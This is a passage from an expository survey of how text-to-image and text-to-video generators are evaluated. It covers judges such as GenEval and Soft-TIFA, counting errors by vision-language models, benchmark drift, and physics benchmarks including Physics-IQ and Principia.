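score = (1/N) · Σ [âᵢ = aᵢ]

The language model may overlook part of a long prompt, and then nothing checks that part.

Kamath and colleagues combined the two ideas in Soft-TIFA, the judge for GenEval 2. Because templates produce the prompts, templates can also produce exactly one question per atom. Instead of marking each answer right or wrong, Soft-TIFA records pᵢ, the probability that the vision-language model gives to the correct answer. It then averages these in two ways:

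arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

Soft-TIFA estimates atom-level accuracy with the arithmetic mean and prompt-level accuracy with the geometric mean. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", FLUX.1-dev drew white bicycles in front of plastic cows but got both numbers wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model behind Soft-TIFA, gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.99 for five of the seven atoms, 0.00000008 for "four" and 0.00000005 for "three". The arithmetic mean is 4.95/7, or 0.71, which is roughly the share of atoms drawn correctly. The geometric mean is 0.01, because two factors near zero make the product tiny.

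The geometric mean is this low only when the vision-language model gives the wrong atom a score very close to zero. If it had given 0.05 to one wrong atom and 0.99 to six correct ones, the geometric mean would be 0.65, even though the picture fails. That probably helps to explain why Soft-TIFA's prompt-level scores were higher than people's for all eight generators in the study. On the original prompts, Soft-TIFA gave Qwen-Image 33.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6, while people gave them 26.8 and 31.0, so Soft-TIFA widened Gemini's lead from 4 points to 11. The atom-level scores were much closer, within two points of people's for the four newest generators. The exception was verbs, where people accepted 65 per cent on average and Soft-TIFA gave 31.

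### The GenEval audit

To find out whether GenEval's judge still worked, Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments. They used eight generators to make one picture for each of the 553 prompts, and six of those generators to make a second set from rewritten prompts. Three people judged each picture, and the majority verdict counted. The table gives the results for the original prompts, and the calculation behind its last column is explained below.

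| Generator | GenEval's judge | People | Difference | Difference if the judge erred on a fixed 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2 | +3 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3 | −2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5 | −9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7 | −9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10 | −8 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −9 | −13 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11 | −14 |
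| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −18 | −15 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets a lower automatic score than Bagel and Qwen-Image, but people rate it well above Bagel and about level with Qwen-Image. Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap between automatic scores and human judgments "benchmark drift" and trace it to two changes.

Automatic judges make errors partly because generators now make pictures unlike the COCO photographs the detector was trained on. Those photographs usually show a dining table from above, with chairs or people around it. When Bagel drew a dining table differently, the detector missed it and labelled something in the picture a bench. For "a toothbrush above a bus", Bagel put the toothbrush in the right place, but the detector labelled it a bird. COCO photographs show birds in the sky and toothbrushes in bathrooms. The scoring rules also cause errors. A suitcase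 correctly drawn under a table can fail because their bounding boxes overlap too much.

The prompts also became easy. People accept about 95 per cent or more of the images the four strongest generators make from rewritten prompts, so the benchmark can barely distinguish between them.

Easier prompts can also widen the gap without any change in the judge. Suppose it misjudges a fixed share e of all pictures, good and bad alike, and people accept a share h. Its score is then

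h·(1 − e) + (1 − h)·e

and the difference from the human score is e·(1 − 2h). When half the pictures are good, the two kinds of mistake cancel. When 93 per cent are good, nearly every mistake fails a good picture. The last column of the table uses e = 0.17, the rate at which the judge disagreed with people in 2023. It follows the measured differences fairly closely, so most of the apparent drift could come from better generators meeting a judge that was always this inaccurate.

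However, a fixed error rate can't explain all of it. With rewritten prompts, people accepted 95.3 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's pictures and 94.8 per cent of Qwen-Image's, while the judge gave them 79.6 and 87.2. Since people considered the two generators about equally good, the judge's gap of almost eight points is presumably there because Qwen-Image's pictures suit the detector better. Errors that differ between generators in this way do the most harm when the scores are used to rank them.

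Pramanik and colleagues also tested GenEval's judge against people. On 500 pictures from six commercial models, they found essentially no correlation between its scores and human ratings (−0.03). Their own judge had a correlation of 0.22, but this fell to 0.10 when they stopped rounding the average human rating.

Human scores also vary between studies. Ghosh and colleagues' annotators accepted 57 per cent of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures in 2023, compared with 42.5 per cent in the later audit. The two studies used different pictures and questions, but the gap is large enough to make any single human score seem less reliable.

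### Vision-language judges drift too

Kamath and colleagues compared judges using AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct picture higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one (chance is 50 per cent). With Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5 per cent on GenEval 2, compared with 92.4 for VQAScore and 91.6 for TIFA. Nearly all of Soft-TIFA's advantage over VQAScore came from pictures made with rewritten prompts (94.4 against 90.5), and the two were almost tied on the original prompts.

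They then repeated the test with three vision-language models released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each model judged pictures from generators older than itself well, but did progressively worse on pictures from newer ones. Unfamiliar pictures seem to explain this decline better than easier prompts or subtler mistakes. Easier prompts are an unlikely cause because AUROC does not depend directly on the share of correct pictures. Newer generators may make subtler mistakes, but that would not explain why the decline began at a different point for each judge.

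Soft-TIFA declined much less. With the oldest of the three models it scored 93.0 per cent, compared with 87.0 for VQAScore. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a small question such as "What color are the bicycles?" is less sensitive to an unfamiliar style than a question about the whole picture. They warn that Soft-TIFA may show the same drift once generators have changed more.

Soft-TIFA's results on GenEval 2 may not carry over to other prompts, either. *DynEval* (2026), which introduces a competing judge, reports a score of about 0.71 for Soft-TIFA on GenEval 2, but only 0.39 to 0.60 on three other benchmarks.

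Replacing the model inside a judge can also change the ranking of generators with close scores. When Pramanik and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Llama 4 in their judge, scores fell by about 0.046 on average, and by up to 0.105 for positions. The drop differed between generators, so Imagen 4.0 Ultra, which led Seedream 3.0 by 0.006 on the simple prompts with Gemini, trailed it by about 0.003 with Llama 4. If a judge runs on a commercial model, the company can also change or withdraw that model, after which nobody can reproduce the old scores.

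### Counting by machine

Counting should be the easiest thing to judge, because a picture either has four chairs or it doesn't. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li and colleagues changed only the judge, giving the same 2,280 pictures from Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2 [dev] to five open vision-language models, each with four sets of instructions. The pictures were generated from the prompts described earlier, which asked for a few phones, chairs or traffic lights, or for one object with a set number of parts, such as a clover with its leaflets.

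Half of the instructions asked only for a count. The other half used a reject-or-count rule, under which the model first decides whether anyone could fairly count the objects and, if not, rejects the picture, which then fails. Each kind had versions with and without a few labelled examples. The table shows the five models' results with the reject-or-count rule and examples.

| Judge | Average score compared with people's | Agreement on single pictures (kappa) | Qwen-Image-2512's lead over FLUX.2 [dev] |
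|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 25.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −1.1 | 0.76 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +1.7 | 0.74 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +2.0 | 0.69 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 3n | +3.2 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 | −2.9 | 0.28 | 0.4 |

Every judge's average is within about three points of the human average, so all five look accurate if that is the only check. But Gemma 4 nearly erases a 25-point difference between the generators. Li and colleagues measure this distortion as

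D = [A(g₁) − A(g₂)] − [H(g₁) − H(g₂)]

where A is the automatic score, H is the human score, and g₁ and g₂ are the two generators. All 20 combinations of model and instructions shrank the lead, by 7.5 to 25 points.

People scored a third generator, Z-Image, 4.7 points ahead of FLUX.2 [dev], but Qwen3.5-4B scored it 3 to 6 points behind under all four sets of instructions. The reversal came from one of the seven objects, traffic lights, which FLUX.2 [dev] drew with several signal heads on one pole. The human annotator applied a strict reading of what is countable and rejected most of these pictures, while the judge counted the lights and often passed them. Without the traffic lights, people and the judge both put FLUX.2 [dev] ahead of Z-Image. Two human annotators agreed on whether a traffic-light picture was countable only 86 per cent of the time.

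The reject-or-count rule helped some judges, but not Gemma 3n. For Qwen3.5-27B with examples, it raised kappa from 0.66 to 0.76 and turned a 6-point overestimate into a 1-point underestimate. It also made the model reject some good pictures, so the share of countable pictures with a correct count fell from 96.5 to 93.2 per cent. Examples lowered Qwen3.5-9B's kappa from 0.69 to 0.33 when the software placed the example pictures before the text, away from their labels. They did no harm when each picture was next to its label.

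Splitting the count into yes-or-no questions, as TIFA does, lets errors add up, because each picture needs several answers. Qwen3.5-27B answered 97 per cent of questions like "are there exactly four?" correctly, but it accepted the right number and no other for only 90 per cent of pictures, and for only 63 per cent of pictures of dresser drawers. Stronger models also had trouble counting parts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from the first half of 2026, counted the leaflets correctly in 60 and 57 per cent of the countable clover pictures, respectively.

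Judges count far less accurately when an image contains many objects. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine vision-language models on photographs whose objects people had already counted. With 2 to 10 objects, the models gave the exact number for 62 to 92 per cent of the photographs. With 8 to 80 objects, the range was 11 per cent (Qwen3-VL-8B) to 52 per cent (Gemini 3.7 Flash). Even the strongest models were right for only about one in five photographs with 61 to 80 objects. Most errors were undercounts.

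Jia and colleagues also let the models put numbered marks on the objects and look at the result. This seldom improved the answers, but it showed how the models went wrong. In crowded photographs, the mistakes of the models that could point accurately were mostly skipped objects, and rarely objects counted twice. Li and colleagues found the same tendency in four smaller models. On photographs of 21 to 50 objects, the models' counts were exact 11 per cent of the time and about three too low on average.

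A judge that undercounts crowds can fail a picture with exactly twenty objects and pass one with twenty-three, which rewards generators that draw too many. Judges can also miscount small numbers. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model in Soft-TIFA, scored 62 per cent on photographs of 2 to 10 objects, and GenEval 2's prompts include counts of up to seven. Generated pictures of a few clearly separate objects are probably easier to count than those photographs, but the verdict on any single picture is still somewhat uncertain.

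### Reading a gain of two or three points

New generators often beat the previous best on GenEval by two or three points, but chance alone can produce a gain of two. Ghosh and colleagues made four pictures per prompt and found that the overall score has a standard deviation of about one point across seeds. The difference between two such scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so two equally good generators will often differ by two points and occasionally by almost three. When two generators each pass 80 per cent with only one picture for each of the 553 prompts, chance can move the difference by nearly five points in either direction. Small gains are easier to trust in larger tests. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) had a language model rewrite prompts that only needed more detail. The share of requirements that Stable Diffusion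 3.5 Medium met rose from 69.3 to 72.1 per cent. The test covered about 9,400 prompts from eight benchmarks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Both scores also have to come from the same prompts, the same judge and the same treatment of the prompt. Rewriting alone raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score by 17 points, so a generator tested with rewriting has a large advantage over one tested without it. On the same benchmark, people already accept about 95 per cent of the pictures Qwen-Image makes from rewritten prompts, while the judge gives it 87. If its successor scores 90, the newer pictures may simply be easier for the detector to recognise, which is especially likely if the developers used the same judge as a reward in training.

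Scoring the same outputs with a second judge of a different design is an easy way to check a gain. A detector with fixed rules and a vision-language model are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so a gain that appears under both is more believable. A three-point gain that disappears under the second judge is probably weak evidence that the generator improved.

The best check is to have people judge a sample of pictures from both generators and compute D from that sample. Li and colleagues recommend publishing D with its interval, and calling a comparison unresolved if the interval is wider than the acceptable error. A three-point gain is easier to believe between two versions of one generator, because their pictures look alike and should lead the judge to make similar mistakes. Without a human check, a three-point gain between generators from different companies is too small to show which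 is better.

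## Physical plausibility judged by people, models and reference recordings

The automatic judges described so far mostly check whether a picture shows what the prompt names. A prompt can also imply things it doesn't state. For example, someone who asks for a beach ball and a marble in a swimming pool expects the ball to float and the marble to sink. A picture with both on the bottom includes every object in the prompt but is physically wrong.

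In a video, the implied outcome also has to unfold correctly over time. People can watch a clip for errors, a vision-language model can answer questions about it, or a program can compare it with a recording of the real event. Each method misses some kinds of error.

### Still pictures with an unstated outcome

Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, assembled 1,000 prompts that avoid naming what the picture should show. One asks for Einstein's favourite musical instrument, and another for a tadpole that has undergone metamorphosis. For the prompt "candle in space", a burning candle gets no marks for consistency, because a flame needs oxygen. GPT-4o gives each picture 0 to 2 points for consistency with the implied content (C), realism (R) and aesthetic quality (A), and the score combines them:

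WiScore = (0.7·C + 0.2·R + 0.1·A) / 2

An attractive picture of a burning candle could score up to 0.30, although its realism mark should also be lower. A generator that earned half marks for consistency and full marks for the rest would score 0.65, so a generator can get a fairly high WiScore while producing many wrong outcomes.

*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses 900 prompts, a third of them on physics, chemistry and biology. One prompt originally read "a rubber duck and a metal ball in a water tank". A generator could draw a small tank with the ball resting on the duck and holding it under water, which breaks no physical law. The final prompt specifies a large tank of still water, separate starting places for the two objects and a settled state, so a sunken duck must be a mistake. A language model writes questions for each prompt, and a vision-language model answers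 them from the picture.

Students also scored 640 of the pictures. On the science prompts, the automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the students' scores when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but only 0.51 when a weaker model answered the same questions, so the judge needs the knowledge it is testing for.

Many of the sixteen systems tested failed to infer what the prompt implied. Systems with stronger reasoning often inferred it but failed to draw it, as Nano Banana Pro did with the apples. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) also reports weak results for diffusion models on both benchmarks, and gives the example of Qwen-Image drawing unmelted ice cream in the sun. It attributes this to using the language model only as a text encoder, which passes on the words without reasoning about them.

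Newer systems still seem to have this weakness. GPT-Image-2.5 scored low on GenOlympiad's hard tasks even with rewritten prompts, although that test covers much more than physics.

### People looking for errors

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest human study of physical errors in video. It starts from 2,486 real clips, each showing one clear physical process, such as pouring, cutting or melting. In 1,734 of them the scene is filmed from outside (third-person), and the other 752 come from cameras worn by people working in kitchens (first-person). Five generators produced their own versions of the clips from each clip's first frame and a caption.

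Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees then looked for errors. Two people examined each clip separately, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. For each error, the annotators recorded the time to a tenth of a second, a category, a severity from 1 to 5 and an explanation. This produced 10,990 records, which the study calls reasoning traces. The annotators found at least one visible physical error in 83.3 per cent of the third-person clips and 93.5 per cent of the first-person ones.

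| Generator | Third-person clips with an error | First-person clips with an error | Errors per third-person clip | Errors per first-person clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% | 1.15 | 1.42 |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% | 1.32 | 1.56 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.42 | 1.92 |

Breaks in continuity over time were among the most common errors in both third-person and first-person clips. The other main error was a material in the wrong state in third-person clips, such as a block of ice that grows as it melts, and objects that vanish or appear from nowhere in first-person clips. So the main errors are failures to keep a scene consistent, more than subtle departures from a law of motion.

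These rates apply to scenes chosen because something physical happens in them, and generators would probably do better on clips of a person talking. The expert figures cover only generated clips, so they don't show how many "errors" the same annotators would report in real footage.

A second experiment did include real footage. Sixteen untrained viewers watched an even mix of real clips and generated ones that all contained a clear error, and labelled each clip realistic or not. Zhang and colleagues measured

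J = (share of real clips called realistic) − (share of generated clips called realistic)

The scale runs from 0 per cent for a viewer who never notices the errors to 100 per cent for a perfect viewer. Depending on the generator, the viewers scored 25 to 37 per cent on third-person clips and 48 to 62 per cent on first-person clips. Untrained viewers therefore miss many errors that trained annotators can find, particularly in third-person scenes.

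Vision-language models missed far more errors than people did. The best result among ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, was 19 per cent on third-person clips and 10 per cent on first-person ones. Giving them more frames or more time to reason helped little, and most of them called nearly every clip realistic. Newer models may do better, but these did worst on first-person scenes, where the generators made the most errors and people found them most easily. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generators are trained on little first-person footage. The same shortage may affect the models used as judges, which would make them least reliable on the scenes that most need checking.

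Human judges can also miss errors, because people tend to notice only conspicuous ones. They could easily pass a clip in which a ball falls slightly too slowly for half a second. Annotators cannot see forces or energy, so they have to infer them from the motion.

### Models that answer questions about a clip

*VideoPhy-2* (2025) collects prompts about real-world actions, human ratings of the resulting videos, and notes on which physical rules each video breaks. It also provides an automatic judge, a vision-language model trained further on human ratings. *PHYPROBE* (2026), which introduces a competing judge, found that the VideoPhy-2 judge had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.36 on VideoPhy-2's own videos and 0.24 on VideoFeedback2, another set of human-rated videos. The judge developed alongside VideoFeedback2 scored 0.46 on VideoFeedback2 and 0.20 on VideoPhy-2. Each judge seems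 to have learned partly how one group of raters used the scale.

#### Questions in order of dependency

*Physics Question Scene Graph* (PQSG; Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgment into yes-or-no questions, as TIFA does for pictures, and arranges them by dependency. One prompt describes two grabber tools that drop a ball and a block onto pillows. Its questions include "Are there two pillows?", "Does one grabber tool release the brown tennis ball?" and "Do the pillows visibly deform or compress upon impact?" The physics question depends on the action, and the action depends on the objects. If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no, so the judge doesn't have to assess the landing of a ball that was never dropped. The score is the share of yes answers.

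Language models write these questions well. At least 92 per cent of the generated questions matched ones that people had written, and the generated sets covered at least 95 per cent of the human-written ones. Models are weaker at answering the questions. On 444 questions about 30 clips, where random guessing would get about half right, GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 88.4 per cent of the object questions, 63.4 per cent of the action questions and 64.6 per cent of the physics questions.

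Most of the mistakes seem to come from answering yes too readily. In one clip, smoke shoots sideways out of burning paper like a flare, but the model described it as rising with a slight drift. Smoke normally moves that way, so the model may have relied on an assumption about smoke instead of what the clip shows. If judges and generators learn from similar footage and captions, they are likely to share such assumptions.

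The score's correlation with people's overall ratings of 195 clips was 0.80 when people answered the questions and 0.48 when GPT-5.5 did. The correlation was 0.35 for VideoPhy-2's judge and 0.38 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was just asked for a mark from 1 to 5. The questions are therefore good, and the score should improve as vision-language models do.

PQSG gave Sora 2 a physics score of 0.69 and Veo 3 a score of 0.68, while Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-Predict2.5, a model designed to simulate the physical world, both scored 0.46. Under the dependency rule, an action that doesn't happen also fails the physics questions attached to it, and Wan 2.1 scored only 0.53 on actions. Much of its low physics score may therefore come from events it never showed rather than events it showed wrongly.

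Tuning to the judge also makes a high score easier to reach. Pothiraj and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts in response to failed questions, and a small Wan 2.2 model's average score rose to 81.9 per cent after two rounds. They used the same questions to guide the rewriting and to measure the result, so some of the gain may not be visible to people.

#### One general question or eight specific ones

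*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses eight yes-or-no questions for each of 1,115 scenes, from collisions to chemical reactions. For a knife cutting a tomato, the judge must decide whether the blade touches the tomato and whether the pieces separate. It receives frames from the relevant moment and a short note on the law involved, the expected order of events and the likely failures. The correct answers are fixed before any video exists. Half are yes and half are no, so a judge gains nothing by always answering yes.

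On a sample of 100 scenes, three judges gave the expected answer to 63 to 75 per cent of these questions. When Meng and colleagues replaced every question with "Is this video physically plausible?", the figure fell to 47 to 49 per cent, which is chance level.

This is weaker evidence against the general question than it seems, because a judge that gives one verdict per video will score near 50 per cent against a balanced set of yes and no answers even if its verdict is right. Agreement with people is a fairer test. With the specific questions and the notes, GPT-5.4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human scores, against 0.12 for the general question alone. For Qwen3.5-9B the correlations were 0.20 and 0.19, and for Qwen2.5-VL the general question did slightly better (0.14 against 0.10). Specific questions are useful for showing which part of a scene failed, but none of these scores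 correlates strongly with human judgment.

PhyMetric also counts an unexpected answer against the generator, whether the video was wrong or the judge misread it. On the full set of scenes, with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, the four open generators tested scored between 71.4 per cent (CogVideoX-5B) and 76.7 per cent (Wan 2.2). Switching the judge to Qwen2.5-VL lowered every generator's score by 6 to 8 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest scorers, although the ranking stayed nearly the same.

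#### A score learned from comparisons

PhyProbe does without questions and language altogether. A video encoder that the researchers leave unchanged turns the clip into numbers, and a small network turns those into a violation score s, trained on about 371,000 pairs of videos. Most of the training uses comparisons, with the probability that clip A breaks physics more badly than clip B modelled as

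P(A worse than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Other parts of the training pull the score towards human ratings, towards 0 for real videos and towards 1 for clearly impossible ones.

The final score ranked a generated clip above a real one in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. When both clips were generated, it agreed with the human ranking in 66 per cent of pairs on VideoPhy-2 and 75 per cent on VideoFeedback2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training, agreed in 71 and 74 per cent. The 98 to 99 per cent result is weak evidence that the score measures physical plausibility, because a network can recognise generated footage by its texture without using motion.

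PhyProbe also predicted which videos people prefer overall, and on one preference benchmark it beat models trained to predict preferences. The researchers argue that physical errors usually come with other flaws, but the result could equally mean that the score partly measures how good a video looks. They acknowledge this problem and know of no benchmark that varies the physics while keeping the quality, scene and generator the same.

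Human ratings may have the same flaw. In the study by Pothiraj and colleagues, people's overall ratings correlated at 0.85 with their physics ratings but only 0.44 with their object ratings. Viewers may care most about physics, or they may mark the physics down when they dislike the clip.

### Comparison with a real recording

Recordings of real events make it possible to test physical plausibility without relying on a judge's beliefs. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) presents Physics-IQ, which uses recordings of 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, optics, thermodynamics and magnetism. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. In others, a kettlebell or a sheet of paper drops onto a pillow. The team performed each experiment twice and filmed it with three fixed cameras, producing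 396 eight-second clips.

The generator receives a description of the scene and either the first three seconds or, more often, just the frame at the three-second mark. It then produces the next five seconds. A program marks every pixel whose brightness changes noticeably from frame to frame, both in the generated clip and in the real one, and compares the two sets of marks, A and B:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

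The first version of this overlap compares only where anything moved, regardless of when. The second compares the marks frame by frame, so the motion also has to happen at the right moment. The third weights each pixel by how much of the time it was active, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. A fourth measure is the average squared difference between the pixel values.

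Two real takes of the same experiment don't match perfectly either. Their overlap in place averages about 0.68. Physics-IQ therefore divides each average overlap by the one for the two real takes, averages the three ratios, and subtracts the extra pixel error:

score = ⅓ · Σ (overlap with generated clip / overlap between real takes) − (pixel error of generated clip − pixel error between real takes)

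A score of 100 per cent means that a generated clip resembles the recording as closely as a second take does. In the first results, from January 2025, Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5 per cent, when given several frames. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 per cent, and the original Sora came last at 10.0 per cent. By mid-2026, the best published score was 62.6 per cent.

Sora's clips were also the hardest to tell from real footage, with Gemini 1.5 Pro picking out the generated clip in only 55.6 per cent of pairs. Motamed and colleagues concluded that visual realism and physical understanding are unrelated. Eight model versions are too few to establish that, and Sora lost marks for cutting to new shots and moving the camera, which changes pixels across the whole frame. Individual clips show more clearly that a realistic video can get the physics wrong. For a scene in which a burning match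 goes into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 produced a sharp, realistic clip in which a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

#### What the audit corrected

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the 198 videos used for scoring. They found that 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a duck but didn't give its speed, and one generator made the ball stop before it reached the duck. The new prompt says that the ball hits the duck. In recordings of falling objects, the tools that released them kept moving and the scoring counted that movement, so the team froze those areas of the picture.

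They also rewrote every prompt to suit each generator. The old prompts asked for no camera movement, and since generators handle negation badly, the new ones describe a fixed, locked-off shot instead. Finally, they replaced the overall formula with a score for each video:

score = ¼ · [ min(1, pixel error between takes / pixel error of generated clip) + Σ min(1, overlap with generated clip / overlap between takes) ]

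The four measures now count equally, none can exceed its upper limit, and readers can trace a low total to particular experiments. The table compares the two evaluations for six image-to-video models, each run four times.

| Model | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
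| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

The new formula alone did not change the ranking, but the new prompts and cleaned recordings did. Sora 2 gained most because the new prompts greatly reduced its unwanted camera movement, so much of its earlier deficit had little to do with physics. Wan 2.2 lost most from the cleaning, which suggests that some of its earlier lead came from matching irrelevant movement.

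Sora 2 also shows that a commercial service's score can become outdated within months. With the original prompts and formula, it scored 42.8 in October 2025, shortly after its release, but 13.5 in December and 12.7 the following April. The October figure comes from a single run, but repeated runs in April varied by less than a point, so chance cannot explain the drop. OpenAI had evidently changed the service without changing its name.

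#### One recording, many valid outcomes

Even after these corrections, Physics-IQ compares each clip with one version of events. A single frame of a rolling ball does not show its speed, so a physically sound clip can score low because its ball moves at a different speed. That is probably one reason why VideoPoet scored 29.5 with several frames and only 20.3 with one. The second take allows for small differences between repetitions of the same experiment, but not for details that the frame and prompt leave open.

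A high score does not prove that the physics is correct either. If a generated ball falls along the right line and lands on time, but moves at constant speed instead of accelerating, it crosses the same pixels as the real ball. The spatial overlap is perfect, and only the measures that depend on timing detect the mistake. The models do much better on place than on timing. Under the verified evaluation, Grok Imagine Video got 52.7 per cent for where things move and 21.4 per cent for where and when. The score does not test whether energy or momentum is conserved.

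Developers now also try to improve their scores on the benchmark. *Agentic Physics-Grounded Video Generation via Memory-Augmented In-Context Reasoning* (2026), for example, reports that its correction method improves results on Physics-IQ Verified in all five areas of physics. Such a gain is more convincing if people also find fewer errors in the same clips, because a method can raise the overlap just by keeping the camera still and preventing stray background movement.

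## Physical laws measured in the generated motion

Unlike the films that Motamed and colleagues used for comparison, a physical law does not favour one possible speed over another, because it fixes only how quantities like distance and time are related. A program can in principle measure those quantities in the generated clip itself, but this is difficult because the clip has no known scale and no reliable clock.

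### Twelve laws judged by eye

*T2VPhysBench* (2025) has seven prompts for each of twelve laws: Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation; the conservation of energy, mass, momentum and angular momentum; and four laws about springs, refraction, reflection and moving fluids. Ten generators made clips from these 84 prompts, and three students scored the clips by eye. A clip got 0 if the intended behaviour never appeared, 0.25 if it clearly broke the law, 0.5 if it was mostly right and 1 if it was fully right.

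Wan 2.1 had the highest average score, 0.42, and Stable Video Diffusion the lowest, 0.19. A model would average 0.25 if every clip clearly broke the law, so Stable Video Diffusion must often have failed to show the event at all. No model scored above 0.29 on the conservation laws.

Naming or explaining the law in the prompt usually made little difference, though the score for Newton's third law rose from 0.25 to 0.88 and the score for springs fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Another test asked for impossible events, such as an apple that speeds up with no force acting on it. The low scores on this test are hard to interpret because the paper concludes from them both that models readily break physical laws when told to and that they cannot depict impossible physics.

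People can see that a spring stretches, but they can hardly tell whether it stretches twice as far under twice the weight.

### Why a clip has no metres or seconds

The acceleration measured in a generated video depends on the assumed size of the falling object. Suppose a ball is 30 pixels wide and falls 300 pixels in 12 frames, which is half a second at 24 frames per second. For a fall from rest, the acceleration is 2h/t², where h is the distance fallen and t is the time. If the ball is a tennis ball, 6.7 centimetres across, it fell 0.67 metres with an acceleration of 5.4 m/s². If it is a football, 22 centimetres across, it fell 2.2 metres at 17.6 m/s². The time scale is just as uncertain, because training videos include slow motion. If the generator imitated half-speed footage, the fall would have taken a quarter of a second in real time, and both accelerations would be four times as large.

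In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) first tried to correct the videos' time scale, because generated balls mostly fall too slowly at the nominal frame rate. They estimated one correction per model from 30 clips and applied it to 45 others. The corrected average acceleration for Veo 3 was close to the Earth's 9.8 m/s², but individual falls still ranged from 1.3 to 29 m/s², so a uniformly slow time scale does not fully explain the errors.

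They then did without metres and seconds. If two balls fall from heights h₁ and h₂ in the same scene, h = ½gt² holds for both, so

h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)²

An unknown scale multiplies both heights by the same number, and an unknown clock speed does the same to both times. These factors cancel, and so does g. A relation of this kind is a physical invariant, which means it must hold in any scene that obeys the law, whatever the camera, scale or frame rate. The measurement assumes that the two balls are equally far from the camera. In Veo 3's clips, the upper ball took on average about seven frames longer than the lower one to fall the same distance, and correcting the clock speed cannot remove this difference.

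### Eight pairs of objects

In *Principia* (2026), Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues extended the two-ball test to eight phenomena. They recorded more than 750 videos of paired objects, mostly using mechanical releases to start both objects together, and kept 401 scenes. They then edited the backgrounds and lighting of some of these, which brought the total to 529.

| Phenomenon | The pair | What must hold |
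|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Identical balls dropped from heights h₁ and h₂ | h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)², with t the fall time |
| Restitution | The same balls, after the first bounce | r₁/h₁ = r₂/h₂, with r the rebound height |
| Friction | Blocks of different mass on matching slopes | t₁ = t₂ |
| Rotational inertia | Solid and hollow cylinders of equal mass and radius, rolling down matching slopes | t₁/t₂ = √[(1 + I₁/mR²) / (1 + I₂/mR²)], with I the moment of inertia |
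| Projectile motion | Balls that roll down ramps from different heights and fly off the edge | The ball released higher lands farther away |
| Momentum | Rolling balls that hit blocks | A ball released higher pushes its block farther, and a heavier block moves less |
| Pendulum | Pendulums of lengths l₁ and l₂ | T₁/T₂ = √(l₁/l₂), with T the period |
| Spring | Masses m₁ and m₂ on identical springs | x₁/x₂ = m₁/m₂, with x the extension |

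The friction case shows why pairs are useful. Gravity pulls a heavier block harder, but friction holds it back harder in the same proportion, so mass doesn't affect how fast a block slides. A viewer of a clip with one block could only say that it slid, but when a clip shows two, any difference in arrival time is an error.

Each generator received the first frame of a scene, with the experimenter and the release mechanism edited out, and a prompt. A tracking program followed the objects in the resulting clip. For six of the phenomena, the score is

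S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

where F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal. Take balls dropped from heights of 2 and 1. Their fall times should differ by a factor of √2, or 1.41. If they differ by only 1.2 in the clip, then F₁ is 2, F₂ is 1.2² = 1.44, and the score is 1 − 0.56/3.44, or 0.84.

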